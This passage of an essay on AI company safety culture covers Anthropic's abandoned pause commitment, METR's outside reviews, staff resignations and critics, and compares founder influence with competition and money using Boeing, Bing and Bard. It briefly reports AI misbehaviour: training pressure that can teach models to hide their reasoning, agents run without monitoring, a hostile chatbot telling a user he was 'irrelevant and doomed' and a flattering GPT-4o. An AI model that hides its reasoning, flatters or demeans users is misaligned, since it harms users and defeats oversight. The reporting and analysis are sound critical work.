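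### The promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known commitment was the Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it published in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and matched each with safeguards called AI Safety Levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

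The promise had some effect. Anthropic turned on its third level of safeguards in May 2025, including filters that block requests related to chemical and biological weapons. When it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added the safeguards anyway. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the 2023 policy.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer contains the commitment to pause on its own. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

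- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't show that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that newer models appear before they finish.
- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in AI safety, so warnings from one company were unlikely to lead to wider action.
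- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards that the most dangerous models need. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. Quietly diluting the policy would indeed have been worse. But a promise to pause would have made a difference precisely when the required safeguards were impossible to meet. Anthropic says the third-level safeguards came "at reasonable costs", and it dropped the promise before keeping it became burdensome.

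The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds risk reports every three to six months and public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but doesn't treat as binding. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

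### Restraint without a rule

Anthropic held back again in April 2026, when it declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It gave selected companies and organizations access first, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, although the restriction also advertised how powerful the model was.

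A clearer sacrifice followed in November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. No incident had forced the company to act, and it announced the delay 11 days after selling shares to the public. Zarkesh adds that Anthropic moved a substantial number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, and thinks the company deserves a great deal of credit.

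These decisions suggest that a founder's fear can slow a company down without any written rule. In Weber's terms, they also move some authority from written policy back to a person. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to stop training if safeguards were missing, whatever Amodei thought about competitors. Now he and his colleagues weigh each case. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that it could build AI safely, "we would stop". Outsiders can't check that promise against a threshold.

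The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's main attempt to limit Dario Amodei's power. Its members own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors, so the founders and investors can't simply appoint a board that agrees with them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, relays a critic's view that the trust is weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and that at least one director it chose has shown no visible interest in catastrophic risk. The trust's power would be tested if its directors tried to overrule Amodei on a launch. OpenAI's board lost a similar contest with Sam Altman in 2023.

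### What outside evaluators found

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe through misaligned goals. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them trustworthy. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

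This casts doubt on the idea that fear has made Anthropic safe. Limited capabilities protect a careless company as well as a careful one, and that protection disappears as the models improve. However, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, and it let METR publish it unredacted.

Anthropic's own report also disclosed lapses. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it disclosed that agents with access to sensitive resources had in one case run without monitoring or restrictions, and that training had put pressure on the models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Reason's reporting culture requires this kind of candor. Anthropic's report also has a section on the benefits of its being a leading AI company, so the company's assessment of its own risks includes the argument that it is better for Anthropic to be at the front.

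Anthropic then gave METR better access. From October, six METR employees got company equipment, desks and nearly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk team, according to the Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto what the six publish about risk, though it can remove confidential information.

Anthropic used that right heavily in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a reasonable safety argument and also what a company protecting trade secrets would say. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

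Those conclusions fit badly with Amodei's public position. In September, he had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarized METR's finding as Anthropic developing AI twice as fast as the year before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The training delay came a few weeks later, so Amodei may have been starting to do what he had called for.

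### Resignations and the "not a safe AI company" statement

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Soares recounts that when Anderson Cooper later asked Amodei whether AI could kill everyone, Amodei answered that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately. Amodei played down the criticism of his company, though he didn't call Coxon disloyal.

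Not every resignation is evidence against Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left in February, wrote that "the world is in peril" and, as ArcaMax quotes him, blamed "a whole series of interconnected crises" as well as AI. Someone can leave a careful company because they think the world is too dangerous for them to keep working in an office.

The broadest attack came on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and employees while weakening its pledges, and concludes that it is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the effort, and more than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026),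 in *AISN #86*.

The signers agree on little else. They include Soares, who wants companies to stop building superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI to advance faster. Constantin (2026) also notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face signed, and another signer cofounded xAI, so some signers have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. The signers compare Anthropic with its own claims and say that its rivals are racing too. Anthropic could therefore fail this test and still be the most careful of the leading companies. Mowshowitz similarly says that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

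A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision and had tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. This general defense doesn't address the charge about weakened pledges. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". They may think so because Anthropic is ahead, rather than because it is less careful than others.

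### Can the careful company hear criticism?

Believing that you work for the careful company could make criticism harder to accept. Zarkesh writes that people whose identities are rooted in altruism find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. He was questioning Anthropic's effect on the world before he left, but didn't see the extent of his motivated reasoning until afterwards. 凤凰网 reports that he called the culture a "hive mind" while he still worked there.

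The Washington Post's sources describe a culture built around Amodei. He addresses the staff twice a month in talks they jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". In the company's early years, even applicants for back-office jobs had to pass a "culture interview", which a hiring manager described to one applicant as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". The manager was probably joking. A former employee said colleagues believed that because they were acting responsibly, "it's responsible to acquire more power". The former employee is anonymous, but Zarkesh describes similar reasoning under his own name.

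The most revealing account, *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), is more favorable to the leaders. It describes about eight months that Vendrov spent in a junior job at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, when the company had some 40 employees. He found its leaders "very responsive to criticism". He doubted that its research would work on much stronger models, and thought its commercial plans were beside the point. But his colleagues argued so persuasively that he could never win. He writes, "I swallow my doubts", and recalls deciding that he needed to work harder and find better evidence.

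Vendrov doesn't describe fear of punishment, so his team might have scored well on a survey of psychological safety. He set aside his doubts because he treated losing an argument as a sign that he was wrong. A company of brilliant people who have thought about AI risk for years may be especially prone to this. When OpenAI's testers said the flattering version of GPT-4o felt slightly off, they were right, though they couldn't prove it was dangerous. A careful company needs some way to act on unease that nobody can yet defend in an argument.

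Vendrov warns that he wrote from memory, favored emotional moments and knows little about today's Anthropic, which has more than 5,000 employees. Former employees also had more practical reasons to stay silent. The Effective Altruism Forum post relays a report that Anthropic put secret bans on criticism in its severance agreements and dropped them only after the outcry over similar bans at OpenAI.

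There is also good evidence on the other side. Two employees supported Coxon under their own names while still working there. Zarkesh describes Amodei as driven by "immense care for the world", and he complains about how Anthropic's staff see their rivals, not about critics being punished. He also says that few people leave the company. That could mean most are content, or that few have had the chance to see it from outside as he did.

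### Should companies compete on safety?

Amodei hopes to start what he calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) quotes him as saying that after this has happened five times, "the other company gets really sick of it". Because researchers are scarce, their explanations can put pressure on a rival, but the practice also reinforces every recruit's belief that the other companies are worse.

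Airlines, by contrast, were following unwritten rules against hinting at danger in advertisements by the 1930s, according to Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*. They avoided pictures of mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work. Pan Am broke with this custom in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, says this finally convinced the industry to stop using the word "safe".

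Gioino draws the marketing lesson that talking about safety makes customers think of danger. An Anthropic television advertisement opened with a burning house and showed rows of tombstones, and Altman said he had thought it was satire. The comparison also matters for safety culture, because a company that sells itself as the safe one has more to lose by admitting a fault and a reason not to share a useful safeguard.

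But airlines could keep quiet about safety because governments certify aircraft and investigate crashes, so passengers don't have to work out for themselves which airlines maintain their engines. No regulator yet gives AI companies' customers and recruits the same assurance, so if Anthropic stopped talking about safety, its rivals would feel less pressure to improve.

Competition on safety has produced some changes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and Altman promised access for evaluators soon after Amodei did. Competition can also weaken safety commitments. When Anthropic abandoned its commitment to pause, Mowshowitz asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

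## Do competition, money and control explain the record better?

Competition explains AI companies' haste better than their founders' stories do. Boeing, Microsoft and Google went ahead despite warnings from their own staff, and none had a founder as chief executive. Money explains part of the silence at OpenAI. But neither competition nor money explains why xAI and Anthropic have behaved so differently in the same race, which founders' stories helped start.

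### What each explanation predicts

Competition, money, legal control and selection (who joins a company and who leaves) should each leave different evidence behind:

- If competition is the cause, a company will start to hurry when a rival moves, even if its own leader stays the same.
- If money is the cause, people will speak more freely once their pay and shares no longer depend on keeping quiet.
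- If legal control is the cause, warnings will fail where nobody can overrule or dismiss the leader, and succeed where somebody can.
- If selection is the cause, employees will share the company's beliefs from their first day, and replacing the founder will change little.

If the founder's story is the cause, people will dismiss warnings in the name of the mission, and their behavior will change when the founder arrives or leaves, even if rivals, pay and ownership stay the same.

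Competition and money are easy to confuse because a company's rivals usually threaten its revenue, but people also hurry when there is no profit to make. Kroll and colleagues recount that the US Navy, under Cold War pressure, cut safety-critical work from the overhaul of the submarine USS *Scorpion* to return it to service sooner. The submarine was later lost in an accident.

### Boeing

William Boeing, who founded his company in 1916, once trampled on some badly cut wooden ribs in his factory until they broke, and said he would rather close the shop than send out such work. A century later, his successors were rushing to match Airbus's new A320neo. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), that pressure led Boeing to cut costs, protect the 737 MAX's schedule and avoid slowing the production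 line.

The MAX had larger engines that made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. During development, one engineer objected to the software relying on a single sensor, as it did, and in June 2016 others asked whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Colleagues dismissed these concerns or dealt with them inadequately, and Boeing didn't tell pilots the software existed. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

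Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the planes, warned his superiors in the summer of 2018 about exhausted workers and quality problems, and advised them to stop the line temporarily. Boeing kept it running, and he retired in frustration that August. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and then to every member of the board. The directors never replied, and the second plane crashed less than three weeks after his letter to them. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described caused either crash, so listening to him might not have saved anyone. But the board's failure to respond shows that directors can ignore a detailed warning even without a charismatic founder influencing them.

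In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who checked designs on the regulator's behalf said they had experienced undue pressure. When Congress asked about this figure, Muilenburg answered that 97% understood how to report such pressure, but understanding how to report it doesn't mean they felt safe doing so. In a report the FAA published after the crashes, an expert panel found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. People the panel interviewed doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

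The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, had political reasons to be hard on Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But competition doesn't perfectly explain the record either. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software, yet it let the planes fly until after the second crash. The FAA had no competitors or share price, and the committee attributes its decision to its closeness to Boeing.

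### Bing

Satya Nadella, who ran Microsoft when it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, was a hired chief executive. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a recording from autumn 2022, in which a vice president, John Montgomery, told the ethics and society team that pressure from Nadella and the chief technology officer to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly was "very very high". When an employee asked Montgomery to reconsider moving most of the team to other jobs, he declined because "the pressures remain the same".

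The team shrank from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after this reorganization. Microsoft eliminated it in March 2023, as part of 10,000 layoffs. The company said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI overall, and it kept a central office that wrote the rules. Former team members replied that their job had been to turn those rules into product designs.

Microsoft also missed an early warning. In November 2022, a user in India complained on the company's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told him he was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*) couldn't confirm that the messages were authentic, but they resembled the hostile replies that Bing's users got three months later. Microsoft confirmed that it had begun testing Sydney in India in late 2020 and that the chatbot was a precursor of the new Bing.

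After the Bing launch, Microsoft's chief technology officer said that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". OpenAI also makes this argument for releasing early, but in this case a test outside the lab had apparently already revealed the problem. According to HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, Nadella told *Wired* that Microsoft hadn't launched the chatbot the first day he saw it, because it needed "a lot of work to build a safety harness".

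OpenAI had advised Microsoft to go more slowly. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Microsoft went ahead without the further training OpenAI recommended. In this case, the company with the charismatic founder was more cautious. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason for its advice, since Bing would compete with ChatGPT.

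### Bard

Google is the best before-and-after test of competition because Sundar Pichai, another hired chief executive, ran it throughout. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google was so careful with its most advanced models that some of its own engineers struggled to get access to them. That December, its leaders declared a "code red" and became willing to take more risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation that drew on 18 current and former employees.

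The change affected Google's launch rules within weeks. Google scored each product's readiness in several categories. Jen Gennai, who led its AI governance, told her team that a product might launch with a score of 80% or 85% on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Child safety still required 100%. Google then announced its chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft was due to present the new Bing. The announcement was so rushed that a Fast Company Middle East journalist got only a couple of hours' notice.

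Employees who tried Bard reported that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash. One wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed. In March, members of Gennai's team concluded that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said she overruled them. Gennai said she added to their list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards. Google opened Bard to the public that month as an "experiment".

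Some employees thought Google had done enough testing and that Bard was safer than its competitors. But people who worked on AI ethics said speaking up had become futile. They had spoken up, and many colleagues had agreed with them, so the problem was mainly that Google's leaders didn't act on what they heard.

Competition from ChatGPT doesn't explain all of Google's trouble with dissent. Google pushed out the leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared. Employees said the departures were a turning point, after which colleagues wondered how to do ethical AI work without risking their jobs.

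Boeing, Bing and Bard show that silence and haste can occur without a charismatic founder. Such founders could still contribute to both, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though people who have never smoked also get it.

### Money

Money affects companies and their employees differently. A company needs revenue and investors. Microsoft told its investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year. Employees have salaries and may have shares, and OpenAI's staff were at risk of losing a chance to sell theirs when they demanded Sam Altman's return in 2023.

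The timing of public criticism at OpenAI also suggests that money mattered. "A Right to Warn" appeared the month after the company stopped threatening former employees' equity. That change would not have given someone who had kept quiet out of devotion to Altman a new reason to speak. But the scandal over the company's non-disparagement agreements had also made people angry, which could explain the timing too. Money also didn't silence everyone, since Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign an agreement.

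Financial pressure can lead a company to withhold a model as well as to release it early. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, and asked whether companies would release AI that could speed up AI research. In 10 interviews, people mentioned financial pressure to do so. One startup founder said that AI companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. But in 12 interviews, people expected companies to keep such systems to themselves so that competitors couldn't benefit. A company that withholds a powerful model may therefore be protecting its lead rather than the public.

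Founders may also respond to money differently from hired executives, since stock options had little effect on founders in the product-recall study.

### Legal control

Legal power to dismiss a chief executive achieves little if directors don't use it in time or can't make the dismissal last. Boeing's board replaced Muilenburg in December 2019, nine months after the second crash. His successor, David Calhoun, was one of the directors who hadn't answered Pierson's letters. OpenAI's board acted early, but its dismissal of Altman lasted only five days.

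Some founders have set up their companies so that directors can't even try to challenge them. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for her AI company, Thinking Machines, without disclosing a product. Future Nexus' *In Founders We Trust* (2025), a newsletter article, says the company's board structure gives her "unilateral control". Elon Musk runs both xAI and its owner, SpaceX. Anthropic has a trust that chooses directors, but nobody knows whether those directors would stand up to Dario Amodei.

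Control probably affects how far a determined leader can go. Musk could treat safety rules as censorship because nobody at xAI could overrule him. Control explains less about why a leader wants to hurry, because a chief executive whom nobody can dismiss is also free to move slowly, even if that disappoints investors.

### Selection

People who worked at AI companies told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for such companies. The researchers don't report how many people said this and have no data on whether doubters leave. Still, the two groups they interviewed clearly differed. Those at leading AI companies regularly discussed AI that improves itself and said their leaders encouraged it. An academic said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

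Selection alone can fill a company with believers, even if the founder changes nobody's mind. Suppose a field has 200 believers and 800 skeptics, and 30% of the believers but only 3% of the skeptics take jobs at an AI company. The company hires 60 believers and 24 skeptics, so believers make up 71% of its staff, compared with 20% of the field. If 10% of the believers and 30% of the skeptics then leave each year, and nobody replaces them, believers make up 84% of the remaining staff after three years.

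People may also become believers at work. One interviewee thought the difference came mostly from seeing progress firsthand and from the failure of earlier arguments that it would stop. Skeptical interviewees pointed out that companies have to impress investors, which rewards exaggeration. The sample can't settle the matter, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and the researchers found ten of them through personal contacts and recommendations.

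People who believe AI will be powerful can also worry about it. Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Selection therefore explains why employees at AI companies rarely question whether to build the technology, but not why they would neglect its dangers. The founder's story may also contribute to selection by attracting people who believe AI will be powerful.

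### How responsible people can make up an irresponsible company

A company can take a risk that every one of its employees would rather avoid. Suppose it has a 30% chance of going bankrupt if it delays a product. Launching now would cut that to 10%, but add a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The company's chance of survival is 70% if it waits and 85% if it launches. An investor who counts only money would prefer to launch, because the shares are worthless after either bankruptcy or catastrophe.

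The employees may still not stop the launch. An engineer who refuses to help expects the company to find a replacement, so refusing would mean losing their job without changing the outcome. A hundred engineers refusing together might succeed, but each has to trust the other 99 to refuse too. Many will also reason that a surviving company can do more good than a bankrupt one, especially if a worse competitor would take its place. Employees at several companies can each believe their competitors are worse, but they can't all be right.

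Information gets divided too, so each person can make a sensible decision based on what they know and still contribute to a reckless one. Pierson knew about the factory but nothing about the software that brought down the planes. At OpenAI, the people who had seen the agents' message board in May 2026 weren't the ones who decided to restart the tests in July. At Google, employees said the company had separated the teams working on AI products so that few people could see all of the work.

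One weakness of this argument is that investors and executives would die in the catastrophe too. They would treat it like bankruptcy only if they thought it very unlikely, or thought somebody else would cause it anyway. Employees also have more power than the argument implies. OpenAI's researchers are hard to replace, and they persuaded the company's president to stop funding a super PAC. The argument explains how a company of decent people can make bad decisions, but it applies to nearly every large company, so it can't explain why some are more careful than others.

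### The explanations against the events

In this table, "unclear" means that the known facts neither support nor contradict an explanation. If two explanations both fit an event, the event isn't evidence for one over the other.

| Event | Founder's story | Competition | Money | Legal control | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing keeps its production line running after the first crash | Misfit | Fits | Fits | Misfit | Unclear |
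| Microsoft launches the Bing chatbot | Misfit | Fits | Fits | Unclear | Misfit |
| Google launches Bard | Misfit | Fits | Fits | Unclear | Misfit |
| OceanGate sends home a contractor without an "explorer mindset" | Fits | Unclear | Unclear | Fits | Unclear |
| OpenAI's staff demand Altman's return | Fits | Unclear | Fits | Misfit | Unclear |
| Former OpenAI employees keep quiet until May 2024 | Misfit | Unclear | Fits | Unclear | Unclear |
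| OpenAI tests GPT-4o in a week | Unclear | Fits | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's executives reject complaints about monitoring because of shipping dates | Unclear | Fits | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI loosens Grok's restrictions | Fits | Fits | Unclear | Fits | Unclear |
| Anthropic delays training by six weeks | Fits | Misfit | Misfit | Unclear | Fits |

Several of these judgments are debatable. For example, Anthropic's delay could have protected its reputation, and therefore its share price. The rows also aren't a random sample, so counting how many fit each explanation would prove little.

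Competition fits most of the cases of haste, but that is weak evidence, because every one of these AI companies always has rivals. Nor can it easily explain why companies in the same race behave differently. xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report, while Anthropic gave up at least six weeks of training. Their positions in the race may account for some of this, since xAI was behind and wanted attention, while Anthropic was ahead and could more easily wait. But each company also acted much as its founder's beliefs would suggest, since Musk considered restrictions on Grok dangerous, while Amodei considered unrestrained AI dangerous.

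### A story that starts a race

Founders' stories and competition overlap as causes, because the stories led people to start some of the competing companies. OpenAI began as a counterweight to Google, Anthropic as a breakaway from OpenAI, and xAI as Musk's answer to rivals he distrusted. In each case, the founders acted on a belief that other people couldn't be trusted with the technology.

A founder's story can also raise money. Investors in Thinking Machines had no public product to judge, so Murati and her team must have been much of what they were paying for. Future Nexus describes investment on that scale as "less about due diligence and more about faith". But investors eventually want growth, which the founder then has to deliver. Amodei's company, Anthropic, gave up its promise to pause partly because its rivals hadn't made the same promise, and by then others were citing Anthropic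 among the rivals that gave them reason to hurry.

This makes the founders' influence hard to measure. Suppose founders' stories bring two extra companies into the race, and each extra rival makes every company cut product testing by a week. Every company then loses two weeks of testing, including those with hired chief executives. A study comparing founder-led companies with the others would find no difference, which would make it seem that founders don't matter. Google's code red may be a real example, since it was a response to ChatGPT. Boeing is better evidence than Google that competition can do harm by itself, because promises to save humanity played no part in its race with Airbus.

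The AI race might well have started without OpenAI. Google had done much of the underlying research, and some of its employees wanted to release products sooner so that public feedback could improve them. Google or another company would probably have released a popular chatbot eventually, though perhaps years later and after more testing. Replacing Altman or Amodei now would not remove their companies' competitors.
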